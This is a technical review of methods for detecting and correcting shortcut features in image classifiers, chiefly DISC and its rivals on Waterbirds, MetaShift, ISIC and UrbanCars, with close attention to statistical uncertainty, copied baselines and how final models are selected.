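average loss + λ (w · v)²

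where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when moving an image along v leaves the score unchanged. Unlike deletion, this lets the other weights adjust while the classifier learns to do without the drain. A single direction didn't capture everything, and results improved when they penalised eight directions, perhaps because drains differ in side and position.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for ordinary training and 56.0% for training on balanced data. With the features the language model chose, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. But the test set has only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and the standard error at 56% is about ten points. A score above the balanced result is therefore only weak evidence of an improvement. Guessing would score about 50%, so even the balanced classifier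 was poor.

The process was also not fully autonomous, because it depended on drain labels, although the language model never saw them. Fel and colleagues used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays by drain status, which supplied the exceptions that the training set lacks. They also needed drain labels to choose the number of directions and the other settings, which they did by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A hospital that didn't already suspect drains wouldn't have the balanced X-rays or the labeled validation images.

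### Letting a model write the list

In all these methods, someone or something has to supply the candidates. *S²COPE* trains a vision-language model to write them. The model proposes 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores a description c by how well it picks out its own image x from a batch:

R(c, x) = log [exp(t_c · v_x / τ) / Σ exp(t_c · v_x′ / τ)]

t_c and v_x are CLIP's vectors for the description and the image, the sum runs over all images x′ in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. "Close-up photograph" fits many images about equally, so it scores low, while "green circular patch" fits only a few and scores high. Training makes the model more likely to produce higher-scoring descriptions. The researchers trained the model on unlabelled nature photographs, and it named the coloured patches in ISIC without further training.

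The researchers chose the concepts to filter on by grouping similar ones, ranking the groups by how well they identified a collection of benign lesions known to include patches, and keeping the top ten. They then removed the 6,463 training images that matched these concepts. A person could probably have picked out "orange circular marker" from the names, but the researchers didn't test this. An added patch caused errors on 74.9% of images before the repair and 59.9% after it, but the two rates cover different sets of images because the researchers counted only the lesions that each classifier got right before they added the patch.

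Ghosh and colleagues correct for several suspected concepts at once. A language model proposes attributes that might explain the classifier's errors, and their method, LADDER, labels an image as having an attribute if the attribute's estimated probability is above 0.5. For each attribute, LADDER fine-tunes a separate copy of the final layer on a balanced set of held-out images. A new image goes to the copy whose attribute it matches best. This avoids balancing every combination of attributes, but a picture with both a bed and a leash gets a final layer that corrects for only one of them.

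Images with several shortcuts seem to be a wider problem for methods that rely on a language model. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that such methods did worse on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, than a plain linear classifier with no debiasing. Replacing the language model's suggestions with correct descriptions of the shortcuts did not close the gap, so a better source of suggestions would not have been enough to fix these classifiers.

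## How much accuracy is gained, and what the gain is due to

DISC uses a formula to choose the concept. In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared it with twelve other training methods. The table shows its results alongside those of ordinary training (ERM), ERM with simple augmentation (standard random changes to the training images) and the best of the other methods. The first three rows give worst-group accuracy in percent, the last row gives AUROC, and the ± values show the spread over three training runs.

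| Test set | ERM | ERM with augmentation | Best rival | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (shelves) | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 65.7 ± 3.3 | GroupDRO, 66.0 ± 3.8 | 73.5 ± 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 76.4 ± 2.0 | GroupDRO, 90.6 ± 1.1 | 88.7 ± 0.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 35.7 ± 0.3 | ERM with augmentation, 35.7 ± 0.3 | 36.1 ± 1.8 |
| ISIC | 36.4 ± 0.7 | 38.9 ± 1.5 | IRM, 45.5 ± 3.6 | 55.1 ± 2.3 |

The 7.5-point lead on MetaShift is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 201 test pictures of cats, the choice of pictures alone gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. Part of that error cancels when the methods are compared, because all the methods were tested on the same pictures. The three GroupDRO runs also varied a good deal.

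On MetaShift, DISC and ERM with augmentation both had an average accuracy of 75.5%, so DISC's higher worst-group score comes from spreading the mistakes more evenly between cats and dogs. The averages imply that ERM with augmentation classified 83% to 88% of its better class correctly, compared with 77% or 78% for DISC. Moving the threshold between "cat" and "dog" could have the same effect, even in a network that still used beds. DISC's alternating batches of cats and dogs make such a shift plausible.

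On Waterbirds, DISC is 1.9 points behind GroupDRO and level with LISA, which scored 88.5%. Wu and colleagues also gave the minority group extra weight on this dataset, so DISC had some of the group labels that GroupDRO uses. Upweighting alone reached 76.2%. If DISC and upweighting alone were equally well tuned, the rest of DISC adds about 12 points.

On FMoW, DISC beats plain ERM by 3.8 points, but augmentation without any concepts accounts for 3.4 of them. The remaining 0.4 points are well within the spread of the runs. Wu and colleagues write that DISC also has the best average accuracy on FMoW, but in their results it reaches 53.9%, against 55.5% for ERM with augmentation.

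On ISIC, DISC's accuracy is about 5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of its gain over ERM (13.6 of 18.7 points) only brings accuracy up to that 50%, which a classifier could reach by ignoring the picture. Methods that need group or environment labels, such as GroupDRO and IRM, were also at a disadvantage because they had labels only for whether each picture showed hair, one of the seven artefacts.

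### Choosing a concept or blending in anything

Blending a second picture into the training images could help even if the picture had nothing to do with the shortcut. Wu and colleagues tested this with a version of DISC that blends in concepts at random, without using the sensitivities. A second version drops the blending and gives less weight to images that seem to contain the sensitive concepts. A third computes the sensitivities once, from the ERM network, and keeps them fixed.

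| Test set | ERM | Random concepts | Reweighting | Fixed scores | Full DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 36.1 |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 36.4 | 49.3 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 55.1 |

The ERM column comes from the main results, where full DISC scores 73.5% on MetaShift rather than the 72.6% shown here. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also give no spread for these versions, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

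Compared with choosing them at random, selecting the concepts deliberately adds 8.1 points on MetaShift, 5.8 on ISIC, 4.0 on FMoW and 2.8 on Waterbirds. Class balance is unlikely to explain the whole gain on MetaShift, because the version with random concepts scored lower even though it presumably used the same alternating batches.

The contents of the concept bank may explain why selection matters so much more on MetaShift than on Waterbirds. For MetaShift, the random version drew from all six categories, which include microwaves, buses and cats. Unless the filtering module removed them, few of its draws would have shown a bed, and some would have put a cat into a picture labelled "dog". For Waterbirds, the bank held only colour, texture and nature concepts. Nearly a third were nature concepts, so a random draw was quite likely to be a landscape.

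The random version apparently also drops the rule about which class receives each concept, so it could blend beds into cat pictures as well as dog pictures. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of choosing the concept and choosing the class. Separating the two would have required a version that blended the right concepts into both classes.

Random blending by itself raised scores on some datasets. On Waterbirds, it scored 9.7 points more than upweighting alone, but on MetaShift and FMoW it did worse than ordinary augmentation. On ISIC, it raised the AUROC from 36.4% to 49.3%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. A network that had learned very little from the faded pictures would score about the same, so this increase doesn't show that the network had begun to recognise melanomas.

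Wu and colleagues also report that DISC beat ERM by 13.1% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions. Those corruptions don't favour one class, so some of the benefit of blending seems to be general robustness. The benefit may also depend on retraining the whole network, since Enouen and Galhotra found that mixing alone helped little on Waterbirds when they retrained only the final layer.

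The reweighting version seems to do badly, but it was a weak test of reweighting. The weight of image j is

exp(−Σᵢ Pᵢ · max(0, cos(zⱼ, vᵢ)))

where zⱼ is the encoder's output, vᵢ is the vector for concept i, and Pᵢ is the concept's sampling probability for the image's class. The probabilities add up to 1 and a cosine can't exceed 1, so every weight lies between 0.37 and 1. No image can count more than 2.7 times as much as another. In practice the range would be narrower still, since an image with a cosine of 0.3 to every sensitive concept would have a weight of 0.74. To make background and class independent on Waterbirds, some images would have to count about 50 times as much as others.

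The weights are so similar that training is close to ordinary ERM, and the scores on three of the four test sets are within half a point of ERM's. On the fourth, Waterbirds, the separate upweighting of the minority group could account for much of the difference. The ablation therefore doesn't show that blending is better than reweighting in general.

Keeping the initial scores instead of updating them lowered performance by between 2.2 points (on Waterbirds) and 8.0 points (on ISIC). On FMoW and ISIC, the fixed scores gave slightly worse results than random concepts. Wu and colleagues found that suppressing the concepts with the highest initial scores could strengthen the network's reliance on other concepts, which can only be detected by updating the scores. The initial scores may also have been mostly noise, if the ERM network had already fitted its training images.

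### The same figures in later papers

Later papers often list DISC as a baseline, but they repeat its published scores. *DDB* (2025) gives DISC 88.7 ± 0.4 on Waterbirds and 73.5 ± 1.4 on MetaShift. These match the published means and spreads exactly, which new training runs would be very unlikely to do. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* repeats the MetaShift score, and Arefin and colleagues repeat the Waterbirds score. Because the papers repeat published scores, their agreement is not evidence that anyone else can reproduce DISC's results.

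The papers also disagree about whether DISC used group labels. *DDB* marks it as using none, while Arefin and colleagues mark it as using them in both training and validation. *DDB* is right about training on MetaShift, but the upweighting on Waterbirds did use group information.

Papers have copied other baselines in the same way. *Decompose and Compose* takes its MetaShift baselines from another paper, and its scores for LISA (59.8 ± 2.3 worst-group, 70.0 ± 0.7 average) match those Wu and colleagues published. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) still lists the same numbers.

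Copying is a problem because the reported scores for the same method vary widely. For GroupDRO on Waterbirds, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives 87.2%, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives 91.4%, and the comparison by Yadav and colleagues gives 91.6%. DISC's 88.7% is higher than GroupDRO's score in the first two papers and lower than its score in the other two. Scores for plain ERM also vary, from 62.6% to 70.8%.

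### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, a much simpler repair, now does better than DISC on Waterbirds. It starts with an ordinary ERM network, freezes the encoder, and fits a new final layer on images the network hasn't seen. With two classes and a ResNet-50, that layer has about 4,100 weights. The method relies on the encoder having already learned to represent the bird as well as the background.

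The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which fits the new layer on equal numbers of images from every group. DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues and 92.9% in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses those of the validation set to fit the layer as well as to choose settings. The official validation set for Waterbirds contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the 56 in the training set. A balanced subset gives DFR up to 532 images in which the background does not predict the type of bird.

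Some studies had reported gains from retraining the final layer even when the new images were as unbalanced as the old ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no support for its initial hypothesis that ERM squeezes each class's training images towards a single point dominated by the majority group, and that fresh images let the final layer escape this bias. The squeezing didn't occur within the usual training time, or even when training ran more than three times as long.

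They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the ERM stage and the retraining stage. For a fair comparison, they also trained the plain ERM networks on the images set aside for retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its images were better balanced than the original training set. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of an ERM network trained at the same ratio, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds.

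Hill and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from balanced groups. Part of the earlier success on Waterbirds came from taking the fresh images from the validation set, which was better balanced.

Their account also covers Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), a version that trains without group labels. Within a class, AFR weights each image in proportion to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the ERM network gives the correct class, and γ controls how strongly the weights differ. Take a waterbird on land with p = 0.1 and one on water with p = 0.9. If γ is 4, the first counts about 25 times as much as the second, which evens out the groups without anyone labelling them. If γ is 0, only the balancing of classes remains.

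These results support the reasoning behind DISC's third step, that a concept stops being useful once it is equally common in every class. They also weaken the case for using concepts to achieve that balance, because DFR achieves it directly when someone can label the background of about 1,200 validation images. The concept search is more useful when nobody knows which attribute to label, and a test set with a well-known shortcut can't measure that advantage.

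Changes unrelated to concepts can also improve accuracy. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms the encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance before fitting the final layer. On Waterbirds, this raised the unweighted mean of the group accuracies for both DFR and AFR.

### What each method is told

Recent papers usually state which methods use group labels, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also marks which ones need no additional retraining. The table below shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The DISC row comes from Wu and colleagues. The other rows come from Yadav and colleagues, who used the same MetaShift split.

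| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | MetaShift (shelves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 |
| LISA | Yes | Yes | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 59.8 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | Yes | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 |
| DISC | On Waterbirds only | Papers disagree | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 73.5 ± 1.4 |
| DFR | No | Yes, also to fit the final layer | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 |
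| *DDB* | No | Yes | 88.4 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 2.2 |
| *Decompose and Compose* | No | Yes | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 |

The top scores on Waterbirds are too close to rank. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which have 642 test images each, a score of 92% has a sampling standard error of about one point. DISC's 88.7% is now three or four points below the leaders. Arefin and colleagues' CoBalT, which uses no group labels, scored about the same as DISC.

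On MetaShift, DISC scores about the same as DFR and roughly 5 points below *Decompose and Compose*. The newer methods also have higher average accuracy, at 79.6% for *Decompose and Compose* and 82.6% for Yadav and colleagues' method, so their gains can't come only from spreading mistakes more evenly across groups.

The labelling columns are misleading for MetaShift. All its validation pictures show shelves, so the two validation groups are the cats and the dogs, and a group label adds nothing to the class label. The benefit comes from the pictures themselves. If DFR follows its usual procedure here, it trains its final layer on these pictures of cats and dogs with shelves, so it gets more from them than a method that uses them only for tuning. DISC never trains on such pictures, which makes its equal score somewhat more impressive.

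Yadav and colleagues supply a different kind of hint. Their method outlines the animal, has an image generator fill in four new backgrounds, and trains the encoder to represent the same animal similarly in front of all of them. For two versions u and v of one animal, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(z_u, z_v)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_u, z_n)/τ)]

where sim is the cosine similarity between the encoded pictures, τ is 0.2, and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions are more alike than pictures of different animals. Afterwards they fine-tune the network with GroupDRO.

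The prompts for the MetaShift backgrounds specify a bedroom with a bed, a living room with a sofa, a park with a bench and a street with a bicycle. These are the same objects that define the training groups. DISC has to find such concepts in a bank of 224, but this method starts with them. This method's 81.7% therefore measures how well a repair can work once someone knows the shortcut.

Their ablation on Waterbirds also shows how much accuracy depends on ordinary training choices. Leaving out the comparison between versions lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.5% to 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for GroupDRO without generated images. Using the same learning rate for every layer instead lowered it to 85.8%. That 6.7-point drop is larger than the gap between DISC and any method in the table that beats it on Waterbirds.

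The method's lead over DFR also disappears on images of foxes and wolves from NICO++, with autumn and dimly lit scenes kept for validation and testing. The method scored 87.4 ± 3.8% and DFR scored 87.3 ± 3.9%.

Classifiers that predict from named concepts remain much further behind DFR. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* introduces one that scores concepts in separate regions of the image. It reached 72.0% on Waterbirds, about 21 points below DFR, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier model of this type that was tested. DISC avoids this loss of accuracy because it uses named concepts only during training and lets the network use any feature afterwards.

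### Larger pretrained networks

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of repair method. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) applies the same methods to two CLIP image encoders, a ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-L/14, and reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 61.7% | 83.6% |
| GroupDRO | 75.1% | 90.8% |

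The larger encoder added 22 points for Just Train Twice and nearly 16 for GroupDRO. Just Train Twice with the larger encoder did better than GroupDRO with the smaller one, although it had no group labels in training. A new method that reports results only on a large encoder can therefore look better than DISC even if its repair is no better.

CLIP's training on captioned pictures does not guarantee a high score. GroupDRO reaches 75.1% on the CLIP ResNet-50, far below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for it in a comparison using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Some of that difference is probably due to how the network is fine-tuned.

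Large encoders also reduce the training needed for the repair. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains 4,096 parameters on top of a CLIP ResNet-50, which has more than 25 million, and needs no group labels in training. It reports better worst-group accuracy than other methods that don't use group labels, and results competitive with methods that do. On ViT-L/14, its average accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with ERM.

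### Errors in the test sets

Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels in the datasets. *SwordBench* (2026) left MetaShift out of its tests after an inspection of the cat and dog pictures found many wrong labels, including on some pictures that contained neither the labelled animal nor the labelled object. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds also has known label errors, and their results use the uncorrected labels. These sources don't show how many of DISC's errors on MetaShift were correct answers to wrongly labelled pictures. In a group of 201 cats, ten wrong labels would change the score by up to 5 points.

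A high score on Waterbirds can also depend on which species are in the minority groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group but kept the classes and backgrounds the same. Worst-group accuracy then fell notably for most of the existing methods it tested.

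## Checking the repaired model

A better worst-group score doesn't show why a classifier improved. Someone who has used DISC on their own pictures of cats and dogs still needs to check whether the classifier relies less on beds, whether it now relies on something else instead, whether the choice of settings depended on group labels, and whether random concepts would have worked as well. The checks that take the least work come first, since the first two need only the trained networks, the third needs saved checkpoints, and the fourth needs new training runs.

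### Reliance on the flagged concept

On the skin lesion images, the model is fairly sensitive to the three leading concepts early in training. Its average sensitivity to them then falls almost to zero under DISC but stays high under ERM. Wu and colleagues describe DISC's end state as a "sweet spot" in which spurious concepts no longer affect the model.

A curve that stays high is a bad sign, but a low one is weak evidence of success because DISC used the same score to choose its training images. Any flaw in the score therefore affects both the repair and the check. For example, if the "bed" vector misses photographed beds, the score could fall even though photographed beds still make the model more likely to predict "cat".

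The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as the network memorising its training images or a change of scale. For example, if the encoder's outputs shrink to a tenth of their size and the final layer's weights grow tenfold, every prediction stays the same but every sensitivity falls to a hundredth.

An independent test edits the images and does not use the score. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) edits a suspected shortcut, measures how far the classifier's logit margin moves (the gap between its raw scores for the two classes), and compares this with the effect of placebo edits that should not matter. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a user could take held-out photographs of dogs and make two edited versions of each, one with a bed behind the dog and one with a table of the same size instead. If the bed moves the margin towards "cat" clearly more than the table does,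 the classifier still relies on beds. The original ERM network should fail this test. If it passes, the test is too weak to detect the problem.

The placebo has to be the same kind of edit as the one being tested. When Alavi used simple pixel changes as placebos, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. It also flagged 9 of 28 shortcuts that retraining had already covered. Both counts fell to zero with matching placebos, although Alavi switched to these after seeing the first results.

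Measuring the margin is less likely to miss a shortcut than counting changed predictions. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, changing one of them rarely changed the prediction because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas the margin test found all eight.

A small response can also mean that the edit failed. In Alavi's tests with generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had really changed the background. Someone should therefore look at a sample of the edits. If none of 50 randomly chosen edits has altered the animal, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 5.8% of all the edits have altered it.

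### Shortcuts that take its place

A classifier that stops using beds may start to rely more on curtains. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Both cues are unusual for the class in only 0.25% of the training images, but the test set has equal numbers of images with each combination of cues.

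The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its level at the training proportions when one or both cues are unusual. Just Train Twice is listed twice because its results depend on how long the first network trains.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
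| GroupDRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training with GroupDRO and only background labels made the classifier much less sensitive to the background but more than doubled the accuracy drop for an unusual object. The drop when both the background and the object were unusual still shrank, so worst-group accuracy would not have revealed the larger drop for an unusual object alone.

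Just Train Twice has the same problem because ERM learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, ERM's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of the validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, agreement with the background had fallen to 71.2%, and agreement with the object had risen to about the same level. A first network trained for one epoch therefore mostly picks out images with unusual backgrounds, and the second network learns to ignore only backgrounds.

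Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, did best overall. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets. But someone has to name every shortcut in advance and supply a way to alter it.

A model's reliance on a spurious concept is easy to miss when the validation images don't contain that concept. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

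Alavi offers an explanation for replacement shortcuts using a simplified linear model. Each cue adds to the margin if it fits the class and subtracts if it doesn't, and the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. In an invented example, the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

| Picture | Margin before the repair | Margin after removing the background cue |
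|---|---|---|
| Unusual background | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Unusual object | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Before retraining, the classifier got cars with an unusual object right because the background outweighed the object. The retrained classifier no longer uses the background, so it gets these cars wrong, even though its reliance on the object hasn't changed. The worst case has still improved, with the lowest margin rising from −3.5 to −0.5.

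Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds that had a watermark as a second shortcut. Retraining on images with varied backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was unusual fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Varying both backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

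DISC recomputes its scores every epoch to detect whether the network has replaced one spurious concept with another. In the earlier invented example, "bed" had a sensitivity of 0.127 and "wrinkled" 0.027, so 17% of the dog pictures received a wrinkled texture. If blending in beds lowered the "bed" score to 0.010 and the "wrinkled" score rose to 0.090, with "ear shape" still at 0.002, that share would increase to 88% (0.090/0.102) in the next epoch. Few dogs would then receive beds, so the network could go back to relying on beds until the scores changed again.

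This can only work for concepts in the bank, and the bank has no concept for a watermark. It is also unclear how well it works for several shortcuts at once. The skin lesion images have seven artefacts, but Wu and colleagues report one AUROC for all of them, so the model could have come to rely more on one artefact while relying less on another.

Later methods address several shortcuts directly. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) searches for several unknown subgroups on which a classifier is biased, and criticises an earlier method for detecting only one. *DISCO* penalises a statistical measure of dependence during training and is meant to scale to several biases, but is designed for biases already observed.

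If the suspected shortcuts are labeled, the best check is to report accuracy for every combination of them. Otherwise, a user can run the image-editing test on a range of concepts before and after the repair and look for any whose effect has grown. These concepts should include some closely related to the flagged one, such as "pillow" and "curtain" for "bed". Enouen and Galhotra warn that the remaining concepts may carry the signal of a deleted one, and ordinary retraining introduced new background concepts into their bird classifier.

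### How the settings and checkpoint were selected

Training produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and each saved checkpoint. Researchers usually keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images. To calculate that accuracy, they need to know which validation images show a dog on a bed, so a method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose a model.

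Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply when they tuned Just Train Twice and two similar methods for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did well when its first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but worse with fewer or more. The method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) beats earlier ones when all are tuned for average accuracy, but it does better still when tuned for worst-group accuracy.

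The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the settings. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared GroupDRO with several simple ways of balancing the data. For GroupDRO and two of the balancing methods, worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. Wu and colleagues give no rule for choosing DISC's final checkpoint, so a reader can't tell how much its score depends on that choice.

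When only class labels are available, *Change is Hard* (2023) recommends choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy, which for cats and dogs is the lower of the two classes' accuracies. Across 12 datasets, this rule gave worst-group accuracy an average of 2.4% lower than an ideal choice, and it beat the other rules that don't need group labels on 10 of them. But the validation set must contain enough exceptions. If its images had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on both classes, and this rule might well select it.

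The model can also be selected using inferred groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images, assigns the validation images to those clusters, and selects the model by its accuracy on the worst cluster. A DISC user could do the same with DISC's clusters if they separate the pictures with beds from those without.

Even correct group labels help little if the groups are very small. Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of its size without losing much accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA, but at a twentieth, accuracy on CelebA dropped. MetaShift's validation set has only 34 cats, so a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points, and the model that scores highest may do so by chance. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that tuning on noisy estimates of worst-group loss can even harm performance on the worst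 group. When there are many groups, averaging results over the three worst is more reliable, according to *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025).

It is safest to fix the selection rule before training and apply it to both ERM and the repaired model. Alavi uses the last epoch for every method. If DISC's lead disappears under a rule that uses no group labels, the lead came from information the user won't have.

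### Comparing with random concepts

DISC did better with selected concepts than with random ones, by roughly 3 to 8 points depending on the dataset, but results on other data may differ. To run the comparison, a user trains a second model with random concepts, keeping the number of blended images in each class, the mixing proportions and the training schedule the same. For example, a dog image that would have been blended with a bed might be blended with a fence instead.

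The random concepts should come from the same categories as the selected ones but exclude near-synonyms of the flagged concept, because a random arm that often draws "bedrooms" or "headboard" would do part of the real repair. They should also exclude animal parts, because blending a cat's ear into a dog picture could make the label wrong and give DISC an unfair advantage.

Alavi ran a similar control on Waterbirds with watermarks. Random edits raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 76.3%, about a third of the gain from targeted edits, which raised it to 98.2%. Random edits might have achieved more with a better library, since the one used included an edit that replaces the bird with one of the other class but keeps the label. In a separate test on text, selecting edits did not improve accuracy, which was 64.7% when training on all 12 kinds equally and 62.8% with the best selection.

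The number of training runs depends on how much the scores vary between random seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the two versions, each version needs about

n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula is slightly too low when n is small. The table includes the correction, for a standard deviation of 3 points.

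| True difference | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 17 |
| 1.5 points | 64 |

Wu and colleagues repeated their experiments three times. With a standard deviation of 3 points, even the 8-point difference on MetaShift would require four runs of each version. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, because the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. A user should therefore start with five or more runs of each version and use their spread to decide how many to add.

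Each run of the random version needs a fresh draw of concepts, or the result will depend on one lucky or unlucky set. More runs can't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same 201 cats, including the same few difficult pictures. Checking whether the difference holds for other cats requires more photographs.
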